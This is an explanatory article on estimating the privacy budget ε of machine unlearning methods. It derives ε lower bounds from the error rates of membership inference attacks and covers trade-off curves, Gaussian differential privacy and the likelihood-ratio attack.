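# Estimating the privacy budget of machine unlearning with membership inference and hypothesis tests

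## What is a privacy budget for a model that has been asked to forget?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a machine learning model that has already been trained. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Much of the early work responded to privacy law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data in certain circumstances. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an email in which UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

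A privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), measures how well unlearning has removed data from a model. It limits how reliably anyone could tell the unlearned model from one never trained on that data. A smaller ε means the two are harder to tell apart. Researchers took this measure from differential privacy, an older theory of how to publish results about a group of people without exposing any one of them.

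### Why deleting the record is not enough

Deleting a row from a database keeps it out of future models but doesn't change existing ones. A trained model's parameters are numbers that were adjusted to fit the training examples, including the deleted one. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model with as many weights as training examples, where each example affects only its own weight. All weights start at zero. After training, weight 7 differs from zero only if example 7 was in the data, so anyone who can read the weights can tell which examples were used. Shrinking weight 7 almost to zero doesn't hide example 7, because any nonzero value still shows that it was in the data.

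In a neural network, the influence of one example spreads over millions of parameters, and tracing it accurately with little compute is an open problem. That influence can still be strong. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair. A model trained on the picture can learn to answer "chair", which a model trained without it would not do, so that answer is evidence that the picture was in the training set.

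The *forget set* is the set of training examples to be removed, and the *retain set* is the rest. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is to discard the *original model*, which was trained on everything, and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. The forget set has no influence on the resulting *retrained model*, so researchers use it as the standard for judging unlearning. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls it the field's de facto gold standard but argues that this standard should be questioned.

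An unlearned model should sometimes still classify a forgotten example correctly, because the standard for comparison is a model retrained without that example. A model trained on thousands of other cats will recognise a correctly labelled cat that it never trained on. Triantafillou and Humayun's group point out that if the retrained model gets the picture right, a successfully unlearned model should too. Unlearning should remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on that picture. Many papers now use "unlearning" more broadly, for tasks such as stripping a language model of dangerous knowledge, where a few examples stand in for a whole topic. The same group would call the narrower task "untraining", while *Position* (2026), a paper on large language models, would reserve "unlearning" for removal measured against retraining without the forget set. The privacy budget applies to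 this narrower task.

The one drawback of retraining is the computation it takes. Large models can take weeks to train, and every new withdrawal would mean training again. Some simple models have shortcuts that give the same result as retraining. A nearest-neighbour classifier only stores its examples and looks up the closest one, so deleting an example is enough to forget it. For k-means clustering, which sorts data into a fixed number of groups, Ginart and colleagues built deletion methods that ran on average more than 100 times faster than the standard algorithm across six datasets. For neural networks, an engineer can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the models whose parts contained a forgotten example. But if the forget set includes examples from every part, this takes as much computation as starting over. Most proposals therefore begin with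 the original model and adjust it. The result is called the *unlearned model*.

### Two distributions of models

Training a neural network starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order. Two runs on the same data produce slightly different models if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices. Retraining therefore produces a probability distribution over models rather than a single correct one, and so does training followed by unlearning. Because of this randomness, the gap between one unlearned model and one retrained model means little. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the two distributions are close.

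Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, turn this into a definition. Fix a dataset D, a forget set S within it and a training algorithm A. Retraining produces A(D∖S), where D∖S is the retain set. An unlearning algorithm U takes the original model A(D), together with S and D, and produces U(A(D), S, D). Let R be any set of possible models, for instance all those that give the correct label of a certain photograph a probability above 80%. Then U is *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every such set R,

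$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta$$

This definition means that any outcome an observer might look for is about as likely under unlearning as under retraining, up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a small added allowance δ (delta). When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the method achieves *exact* unlearning, as retraining trivially does. The definition applies to one dataset and one forget set; stricter versions require the same guarantee for all datasets and forget sets.

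Both inequalities are necessary. Suppose a method draws from the retraining distribution 90% of the time and otherwise returns a model so damaged that retraining would never produce it. Any outcome is then at most 10/9 times as likely under retraining as under unlearning, so the upper inequality holds with ε of about 0.105 and δ = 0. But the damaged model has probability 10% under unlearning and zero under retraining. Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the lower inequality fails at every ε unless δ is at least 0.1.

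The allowance δ covers rare failures, which can be total. A procedure that normally retrains from scratch, but with probability δ returns the original model unchanged, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Differential privacy has the same loophole. A program that publishes one randomly chosen record out of n, in full, meets the definition once δ reaches about 1/n. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) therefore note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that δ is usually set far below 1/n.

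### The same inequality in differential privacy

Differential privacy uses the same inequality on a different pair of distributions. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single example and every set of outcomes R,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in R]+\delta .$$

Differential privacy protects every example from the moment of training, without any deletion request. Dwork and Roth (2014) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that, under this guarantee, any output is essentially equally likely whether or not a given person joins the dataset. The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices, usually noise that the designer adds. Unlearning requires less, because it has to hide only the influence of the forget set, and only after the deletion request.

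*Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) points out that a model with strong enough differential privacy does not need to unlearn. If the guarantee covers groups of up to k examples, the engineer can answer any request to forget k or fewer by leaving the model unchanged. But perfect unlearning does not guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues observe that a system that publishes its whole dataset can honour a deletion perfectly by publishing the dataset again without the record. Such a system gives no privacy to the people whose records remain.

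Training on every example with differential privacy would prepare a model for withdrawals, but the noise lowers accuracy. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) puts the best ordinary result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, at around 90%, compared with 39.2% for a fully differentially private algorithm at ε = 8. That loss is hard to justify when people withdraw only a few examples.

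### How large is a large ε?

Because ε is an exponent, even a small increase in it can weaken the guarantee substantially. The table shows what three values of ε permit when δ = 0.

| ε | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest probability under unlearning of an outcome that has probability 1% under retraining | Highest certainty of an observer who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
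| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The last column is for an observer who receives one model, knows that it is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and studies it as closely as possible. The evidence can multiply the observer's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so even odds become at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, a probability of $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), tabulates such shifts in belief for ε up to 1; the same formula gives the value for 5. At ε = 5, multiplying 1% by 148 would give more than 100%, so the limit of 99.3% comes from applying the other inequality to the opposite outcome. These values are upper limits, and a method with ε = 5 may give most observers much less evidence.

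Nissim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, an ε between about 0.001 and 1. The US standards agency, NIST (2023), similarly calls ε ≤ 1 conservative in its draft guidelines (completed by Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). It notes that many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20. How much protection those larger values give depends heavily on the situation.

The privacy parameter ε is called a budget because it adds up. Ten differentially private analyses of the same data, each with ε = 0.1, have a combined ε of at most 1, so a data holder can set a total and divide it among analyses. Unlearning papers, including *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), have adopted the term, and ε can grow in a similar way there. In Guo and colleagues' method, the worst-case error left behind grows in proportion to the number of removals, so with a fixed amount of noise the guaranteed ε grows too.

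### Guessing which model is which

The definition covers every possible set of outcomes, which nobody can check one by one. It is easier to study whether an observer can tell the models apart. In machine learning, the standard way to try is the *membership inference attack*, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. The attack works because models often behave differently on examples they trained on, typically with more confidence. In *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) give these attacks as a reason for unlearning, because somebody may be able to infer that a company used a person's data even after the company has deleted it.

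When applied to unlearning, the attack becomes a statistical test. The attacker receives a model and has to decide which of two procedures produced it. Under the *null hypothesis*, which the test keeps unless there is enough evidence against it, the model was trained on all the data and then unlearned the forget set. Under the *alternative hypothesis*, the model was trained only on the retain set. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unlearned models for which the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of retrained models for which the test wrongly keeps it.

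Suppose a company has a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, and one person withdraws a photograph. An attacker shows the photograph to the model and notes the probability it assigns to the person's true age group. The attacker answers "unlearned" if this probability is 0.8 or more, and "retrained" otherwise. To find the error rates, the attacker tries this rule on 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. If 15 of the unlearned models fall below 0.8, the rule wrongly calls them retrained, and the FPR is 15%. If 40 of the retrained models reach 0.8 because the face is fairly easy, the rule wrongly calls them unlearned, and the FNR is 40%.

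Tossing a fair coin, without looking at the model, would give an FPR and an FNR of 50% each. A biased coin would lower one rate only by raising the other, and the two would still sum to 100%. Here they sum to 55%, so either the unlearned models retain some trace of the photograph or the unlearning itself has changed them in a detectable way. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would correctly identify more of the retrained models but misjudge more of the unlearned ones. A small ε, with a small δ, means that no threshold or other rule can make both error rates small at once.

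### Methods with a proof and methods without

Some unlearning methods, called *certified* methods, come with a theorem that gives ε. Most of them move the parameters close to where retraining would have put them, with a proven limit on the remaining distance, and use enough random noise to mask that distance. Guo and colleagues do this for linear classifiers. They take a single corrective step, computed from the slope and curvature of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and mask what remains with a random term added to the loss during the original training. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) instead continues ordinary training for a few steps on the updated data and then adds noise to the parameters. Both methods address the problem of weight 7, because a small leftover reveals little when larger random noise would be there anyway.

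The proofs require knowing how far the parameters are from their destination. This is manageable when the loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest region, but a neural network's loss has many valleys. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, find that most certified methods still require convexity or a unique lowest point, and that only a handful, including *Rewind-to-Delete*, have guarantees for truly nonconvex losses.

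Most unlearning methods used on neural networks are therefore *heuristic*, meaning that they rest on a plausible idea rather than a theorem. One method trains in reverse on the forget set, changing the parameters to increase the error there. Another continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the forget set's influence will fade. SCRUB alternates between the two. These methods are fast and may work well. But reverse training can overshoot and make the model worse on the forgotten examples than a retrained model would be, which is itself a detectable difference. Further training on the retain set may leave most of the forget set's influence in place.

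The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning applies to heuristic methods as well as certified ones. For a given δ, each heuristic method has a smallest ε, possibly infinite, but nobody has derived it. Researchers therefore have to estimate it by running the method many times, retraining many times, and attacking the resulting models. Triantafillou and colleagues compare heuristic methods by fixing δ at a small value, estimating each method's ε from the attacks' error rates, and ranking methods with smaller ε as better.

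## How do an attack's error rates imply a value of ε?

Triantafillou and colleagues can estimate ε from attacks because a theorem from differential privacy links ε to the error rates of every possible attack. If an attack has low error rates, ε must be large, and a short formula gives its minimum value.

### From the definition to the error rates

An attack that answers "unlearned" or "retrained" divides all possible models into two groups. Let R be the set of models for which it answers "retrained". Statisticians call R the rejection region, because there the test rejects the null hypothesis that the model went through unlearning. Write $\Pr_u$ for probabilities over unlearned models and $\Pr_r$ for probabilities over retrained ones. A false positive is an unlearned model that lands in R, and a false negative is a retrained model that lands outside it:

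$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr\nolimits_u[R],\qquad \mathrm{FNR}=1-\Pr\nolimits_r[R].$$

The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning holds for every set of models, so it holds for R. Its first inequality becomes

$$\Pr\nolimits_r[R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr\nolimits_u[R]+\delta .$$

Substituting the error rates gives $1-\mathrm{FNR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$, which rearranges to

$$\mathrm{FNR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}\ge 1-\delta .$$

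Now apply the definition's second inequality to the models outside R, where the attack answers "unlearned". Their probability is 1 − FPR under unlearning and FNR under retraining, so $1-\mathrm{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}+\delta$, or

$$\mathrm{FPR}+e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR}\ge 1-\delta .$$

For differential privacy with δ = 0, Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved that a test with false positive rate γ correctly rejects the null hypothesis with probability at most $\gamma e^{\varepsilon}$. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended the result to any δ and added the converse, that if both inequalities hold for every rejection region, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The converse follows from reversing the same algebra for each set. Triantafillou and colleagues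 adapted the theorem to unlearning, with a fixed dataset and a fixed forget set.

The inequalities also cover randomized attacks, such as one that answers "retrained" 70% of the time for certain models. Using such an attack is equivalent to choosing at random among attacks with fixed rejection regions, so its error rates are averages of theirs. If every fixed attack satisfies the inequalities, the averages do too.

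Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0 and an attack mistakes 5% of unlearned models for retrained ones. The formula for the limits on error rates in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that the attack can correctly identify at most 13.6% of retrained models, however much computing power the attacker has.

### Solving for ε

An auditor measures the error rates and wants ε, so the next step is to solve both inequalities for it. With natural logarithms,

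$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{0,\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

The attacker who tested the age-estimating model had an FPR of 15% and an FNR of 40%. With δ = 0, the two ratios are 0.85/0.40 ≈ 2.1 and 0.60/0.15 = 4. The larger one gives ε ≥ log 4 ≈ 1.39. If those rates were exact, the method could not achieve ε = 1. But they were estimated from only 100 models of each kind, so an auditor should put confidence intervals around them before drawing that conclusion.

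Some papers use retraining as the null hypothesis instead. This swaps the FPR and the FNR but doesn't change the resulting ε, because the formula treats the two rates symmetrically.

Any single attack gives a lower bound on ε, because the inequalities apply to every attack, but the bound may be very low. Tossing a fair coin, for example, gives ratios of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and hence ε ≥ 0, which is true of any method. An unsuccessful attack is therefore weak evidence of good unlearning, since a better attack might succeed. By the converse theorem, the highest lower bound over all possible attacks at a given δ equals the smallest ε for which the method satisfies the definition. For this reason, the organisers of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition ran several attacks on each forgotten example and kept the result of the one that best separated the two kinds of model.

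In theory, the best attack is a likelihood ratio test, which has the lowest FNR at any given FPR by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests. The attacker calculates how many times more likely the observed model is under retraining than under unlearning, and answers "retrained" when this ratio exceeds a cut-off. But as Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained neural networks, so practical attacks replace the whole model with a single score, such as its loss on the example in question.

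### Attacks that see only the model's outputs

Many attackers cannot read a model's parameters and can only submit inputs and record the outputs. The lower bound they obtain on ε still cannot exceed the true value. Suppose an attacker answers "retrained" whenever the model gives the correct age group a probability below 0.8. The models that meet this condition form a set, and the definition already covers that set. Any attack on the outputs is therefore also an attack on the full model, though it ignores most of the available information.

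In differential privacy, this property is called *post-processing*. It means that no calculation on a private result can make it less private. Wasserman and Zhou proved it for δ = 0, and Kairouz and colleagues proved a general version. Sarmasarkar and colleagues rely on it in their audit, where the attacker guesses which batches of data a model has forgotten. The guesses depend on the hidden choice of batches only through the unlearned model, so a guarantee for the model also covers the guesses.

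An attack that ignores information can give a much weaker lower bound on ε. In the linear model where only example 7 affects weight 7, suppose a method shrinks that weight to one millionth of its value without adding noise. An attacker who reads the weights never makes a mistake, and with both error rates at zero, the inequalities fail for every finite ε and every δ below 1. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels would find almost no difference and might conclude only that ε ≥ 0.

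Triantafillou and colleagues nevertheless compare outputs, because attacks on the full set of parameters would take too much computation. They also point to earlier work in which access to the parameters did not always improve an attack. Their estimates are still valid lower bounds on ε, but a low estimate does not rule out that someone with the parameters could learn more.

### Equal accuracy, different ε

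The formula depends on how an attack's errors split between unlearned and retrained models. Every attack in this table has an average accuracy of 77.5% on an equal mix of the two.

| FPR | FNR | Larger ratio (δ = 0) | Implied floor for ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 22.5% | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 40% | 12 | 2.48 |
| 1% | 44% | 56 | 4.03 |
| 0.1% | 44.9% | 551 | 6.31 |

The ratio in the third column is (1 − FNR)/FPR. Its numerator, the *true positive rate*, is the share of retrained models that the attack correctly identifies, so the ratio is the number of correct "retrained" answers for each wrong one. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40%, the attack is right 12 times out of 13 when it answers "retrained". With both error rates at 22.5%, it is right 77.5% of the time. The first attack misses more retrained models, but its "retrained" answers are much stronger evidence, and ε limits how strong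 that evidence can be.

Average accuracy does not show this difference. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that guess whether people's records were in a training set. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. Attack A reveals with certainty whether the records of one person in a thousand were in the training set, while Attack B implies an ε of about 0.002 and is useless in practice.

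The same group tested a simple attack on a real image classifier. The attack, which labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low, was 60% accurate overall. Yet among the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled as not in the training data, it was always right. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

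Their recommendation suits an attacker who wants to identify members of a training set. The definition of unlearning is stricter, because it limits evidence in both directions. An attack that is almost never wrong when it gives one of its two answers raises ε just as much whether that answer is "unlearned" or "retrained". The formula therefore takes the larger of the two ratios.

### The trade-off curve

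A single attack with an adjustable threshold can produce many pairs of error rates, and each pair implies a different ε. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, propose keeping all of this information. Their *trade-off curve* gives, for each false positive rate α, the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach:

$$T(\alpha)=\inf\{\mathrm{FNR}\;:\;\mathrm{FPR}\le\alpha\}.$$

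If the two kinds of model have identical distributions, nothing beats a biased coin, and the curve is the straight line 1 − α. The easier it is to tell the models apart, the further the curve sags below that line. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning exactly when its curve never drops below either of two straight lines,

$$y=(1-\delta)-\alpha\,e^{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=\frac{1-\delta-\alpha}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

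which are the two inequalities drawn as a graph. The first line is steep, the second is shallow, and they meet where the two error rates are equal. A real trade-off curve is often smooth and touches these lines at only a point or two, so a single pair (ε, δ) describes it poorly.

A Gaussian example shows how poorly. Suppose the attacker gives each model a score, and the scores of unlearned models follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of retrained models follow an identical curve centred on 1. The best attack answers "retrained" when the score exceeds a cut-off, and its trade-off curve is

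$$G_1(\alpha)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-1\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Raising the cut-off lowers the FPR and gives the following results.

| FPR | True positive rate | Ratio | Implied floor for ε (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | 69.1% | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 38.9% | 3.9 | 1.36 |
| 1% | 9.24% | 9.2 | 2.22 |
| 0.1% | 1.83% | 18.3 | 2.91 |
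| 0.01% | 0.327% | 32.7 | 3.49 |

Every row describes the same two bell curves, and the implied ε rises without limit as the FPR falls. If retrained and unlearned models are equally common, a model with score x is $e^{x-1/2}$ times as likely to be retrained as unlearned. That factor is 90 at a score of 5 and more than 13,000 at a score of 10. Such scores are extremely rare, but with δ = 0 the definition has to hold for them too.

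### What δ leaves out

The formula subtracts δ from the true positive rate before dividing by the FPR. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this hardly affects the table. At an FPR of 1%, the true positive rate falls from 9.24% to 9.239%, and ε is still 2.22. The subtraction matters only for attacks that rarely classify a model as retrained. For the two bell curves, the implied ε peaks at about 4.38, at a cut-off of about 4.88. At that cut-off, the attack correctly identifies about 5 in 100,000 retrained models and misclassifies about 5 in 10 million unlearned ones. At higher cut-offs, ε falls because subtracting δ outweighs the increase in the ratio of the two rates.

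A positive δ thus makes ε finite by allowing for the rarest evidence, even when that evidence is conclusive. If Attack A is run on randomly chosen people and answers "member" only when certain, its true positive rate is 0.1% and its false positive rate is zero. These rates rule out every finite ε at δ = 0 but are compatible with ε = 0 at δ = 0.001.

A small δ makes ε hard to estimate by experiment. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) points out that the guarantee concerns outcomes with a probability of about δ, so an auditor needs many training runs to see one even once. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this takes on the order of 100,000 models. With a few hundred models, an auditor can estimate error rates of a few percent but cannot find the cut-off that gives 4.38.

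The choice of δ also affects the design of certified methods. As the bell curves showed, Gaussian noise can never give a finite ε at δ = 0, so methods that require δ = 0 need noise with heavier tails, such as Laplace noise. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in simulated logistic regressions with as many parameters as examples. Both versions made a single corrective step and then added noise. As the number of parameters grew from 500 to 5,000, the Gaussian version's predictions came steadily closer to those of a retrained model, while the Laplace version's did not improve. But the Gaussian version allows rare outcomes that reveal more than any fixed ε would permit.

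### One number for the whole curve

Gaussian differential privacy replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a single parameter μ (mu). Dong and colleagues call an algorithm μ-Gaussian differentially private if its trade-off curve lies on or above

$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\right)$$

at every α. In the setting of unlearning, this means that telling an unlearned model from a retrained one is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, which of two unit-variance bell curves a number came from when their centres are μ apart. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, they consider the data basically unprotected, since an attacker can keep both error rates at 7%.

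Suppose a certified unlearning method leaves the parameters at a distance d from where retraining would put them, and both procedures then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. Pandey and colleagues show that the trade-off curve is then exactly $G_\mu$ with μ = d/σ, no matter how many parameters the model has.

The parameter also makes repeated deletions easy to account for. A company that updates its model after each deletion request releases a series of models, which an observer can study together. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) certifies the whole series with a combined μ, the square root of the sum of the squared individual values. Ten releases with μ = 0.1 each have a combined μ of $\sqrt{10}\times 0.1$, or about 0.32, even if people choose their deletion requests after seeing earlier models.

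A single μ is equivalent to a whole family of (ε, δ) guarantees. Dong and colleagues give the exact conversion: an algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private if and only if, for every ε ≥ 0, it is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

$$\delta=\bigl[1-\Phi(t-\mu)\bigr]-e^{\varepsilon}\bigl[1-\Phi(t)\bigr],\qquad t=\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}.$$

The first bracket is the true positive rate of an attack that uses cut-off t to distinguish two bell curves μ apart, and the second is its false positive rate. Setting μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives the ε of 4.38 and the cut-off of 4.88 from the earlier example.

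An attack's error rates put a floor under μ just as they do under ε. Solving the formula for $G_\mu$ gives

$$\mu\ge\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Every row of the table for the two bell curves gives μ = 1, so the result no longer depends on where the attacker sets the cut-off. The bounds for the two attacks with 77.5% accuracy are also closer together. The attack with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40% gives μ ≥ 1.90, and the one with equal errors gives μ ≥ 1.51.

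An auditor might then convert μ back into ε by assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. With μ = 1.90 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 9.4, while putting the same error rates directly into the first formula gives only 2.48. The additional 6.9 comes entirely from assuming that the Gaussian shape continues into tails that nobody has observed. Nasr and colleagues could justify a similar step because they were auditing a training method that adds a known amount of Gaussian noise. The designer of a heuristic unlearning method has no such knowledge. Pandey and colleagues report some evidence for the assumption, since experiments by Pawelczyk and others on removing poisoned training data produced trade-off curves that matched Gaussian ones remarkably well. But those experiments cover only one kind of task, and measured curves provide little information about the extreme tails.

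Some methods have no finite μ, such as the one that returns a ruined model 10% of the time. A ruined model can only have come from unlearning, and no Gaussian curve with finite μ allows such certainty. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single (ε, δ) guarantee with δ above zero never ensures a finite μ. When a Gaussian curve fits badly, the paper recommends reporting the full curve or the tightest guarantee available.

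### Comparing values of ε at different δ

An algorithm with a smaller ε can have weaker protection than one with a larger ε if their ε values are stated at different δ. In an example with Gaussian noise from Gomez and colleagues, an algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, while one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31. The first is harder to attack at every false positive rate, despite its larger ε. The ε of the two bell curves one unit apart also changes with δ, from about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ to about 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

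Even at a fixed δ, ε can be misleading about ordinary attacks. Gomez and colleagues examine an image classifier trained with differential privacy at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on those two values alone, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% could have a true positive rate above 99.9%. The full trade-off curve shows that the true positive rate can be at most 61%.

A guarantee proved at one δ also holds at any larger δ, because a larger δ makes the inequalities easier to meet. A floor on ε measured at one δ is valid at any smaller δ, but it may be too high at a larger one. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues reports floors at δ = 0, so they may be too high at a positive δ. Their proof compares two unlearned models by way of a retrained one, which doubles ε and multiplies δ by $1+e^{\varepsilon}$, and that added slack can be too large for a useful result. A floor of 3 at δ = 0 would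 not contradict a certificate of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because a method that uses Gaussian noise can meet that certificate and still have an infinite ε at δ = 0.

When the lower bound on ε comes from common outcomes, the difference in δ barely affects it. An attack with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40% gives a lower bound of 2.48 at both δ = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so it would refute the certificate of ε = 2. Two experimental estimates are then more likely to differ because of the FPRs the auditors could measure than because of δ. For example, one auditor may have had enough models to measure an FPR of 0.1%, while the other stopped at 5%. A fair comparison needs the same δ, the same range of FPRs and attacks of similar strength.

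## Which attacks can tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the data?

Papers on unlearning use the name "membership inference attack" for three experiments that differ in what varies from trial to trial. Only one of them directly measures the ε in the definition.

### Three comparisons

In the *retraining comparison*, the attacker picks one forgotten example and compares its scores under many unlearned and many retrained models. The attack on the age-estimating model and the threshold attacks in the NeurIPS competition both worked this way. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning compares the same two distributions of models, so the attack's error rates can be used directly in the formula for ε.

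In the *held-out comparison*, every model has gone through unlearning. The attacker receives an unlearned model and an example, and guesses whether the model trained on the example and then forgot it, or never saw it at all. An outsider is usually in this position, since a company would release only the unlearned model. (An outsider who also kept the original model has an easier task.)

The held-out comparison measures the distance between two kinds of unlearned model, which is related to the ε of the definition but not equal to it. Take an image z and two requests. One goes to a model that trained on z, and the forget set includes z. The other goes to a model that never trained on z, and the forget set is the same except for z. The retain set is identical in both cases, so retraining gives the same distribution. Write $\Pr_f$ for the models that forgot z, $\Pr_h$ for the unlearned models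 that never saw it, and $\Pr_r$ for the retrained models. If the method satisfies the definition for both requests with δ = 0, then for every set of models R

$$\Pr\nolimits_f[R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr\nolimits_r[R]\;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr\nolimits_h[R].$$

An attack that gives a lower bound of 3 on the ε between the two kinds of unlearned model therefore gives a lower bound of 1.5 on the ε in the definition. If the attack fails, the ε in the definition may still be large. For example, a method that replaces every model with the same untrained network passes the held-out comparison perfectly, because the result is the same whether or not the original model saw z, but that network is easy to tell from a retrained model.

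The *group comparison* needs only one unlearned model. The attacker checks whether the model's losses on the forget set look like its losses on test data. In a typical version, from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) train a simple classifier to separate some of the forget-set losses from some of the test losses, then measure its accuracy on the remaining losses. Accuracy near 50% counts as successful unlearning.

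The group comparison tests different examples on one model, whereas the definition compares different models on the same examples, so the comparison can err in either direction. If the forget set consists of unusually hard images, even a retrained model will have higher losses on them than on the test data, and the attack will succeed although the forget set has no influence on that model. Kurmanji and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the test images from the same class as the forgotten ones.

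The group comparison can also miss influence that remains. Suppose images differ in difficulty, so their scores have a standard deviation of 5, while any one image's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose also that unlearning leaves every forgotten image's score 1 point too high. An attacker who knows an image's usual score can set a threshold halfway between that score and the raised one and be right 97.7% of the time, which implies an ε of at least 3.76. An attacker who uses one threshold for all images is right only 54% of the time, because the 1-point shift is small compared with the variation between images.

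### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) to score each example on its own scale. It tests whether an ordinary model was trained on a given example, and was not made for unlearning. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the model under attack but have training data that the attacker controls. Each trains on a random half of the available data, so about half the shadow models have seen any given example. The same shadow models can serve for every example.
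2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that it assigns to the example's correct label and converts it to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the example and another to the scores from models that did not. This takes only two means and two variances.
4. The attacker computes the same score for the model under attack and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. If this ratio exceeds a chosen cut-off, the attacker answers that the example was in the training data.

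The conversion in step 2 is called *logit scaling*. Trained networks often produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and scaling spreads these values out. Probabilities of 99% and 99.9% differ by less than one percentage point, but their scaled scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that the scaled scores roughly follow a bell curve, while the probabilities and losses do not. By assuming this shape, LiRA needed 400 times fewer shadow models to match an earlier attack that made no such assumption.

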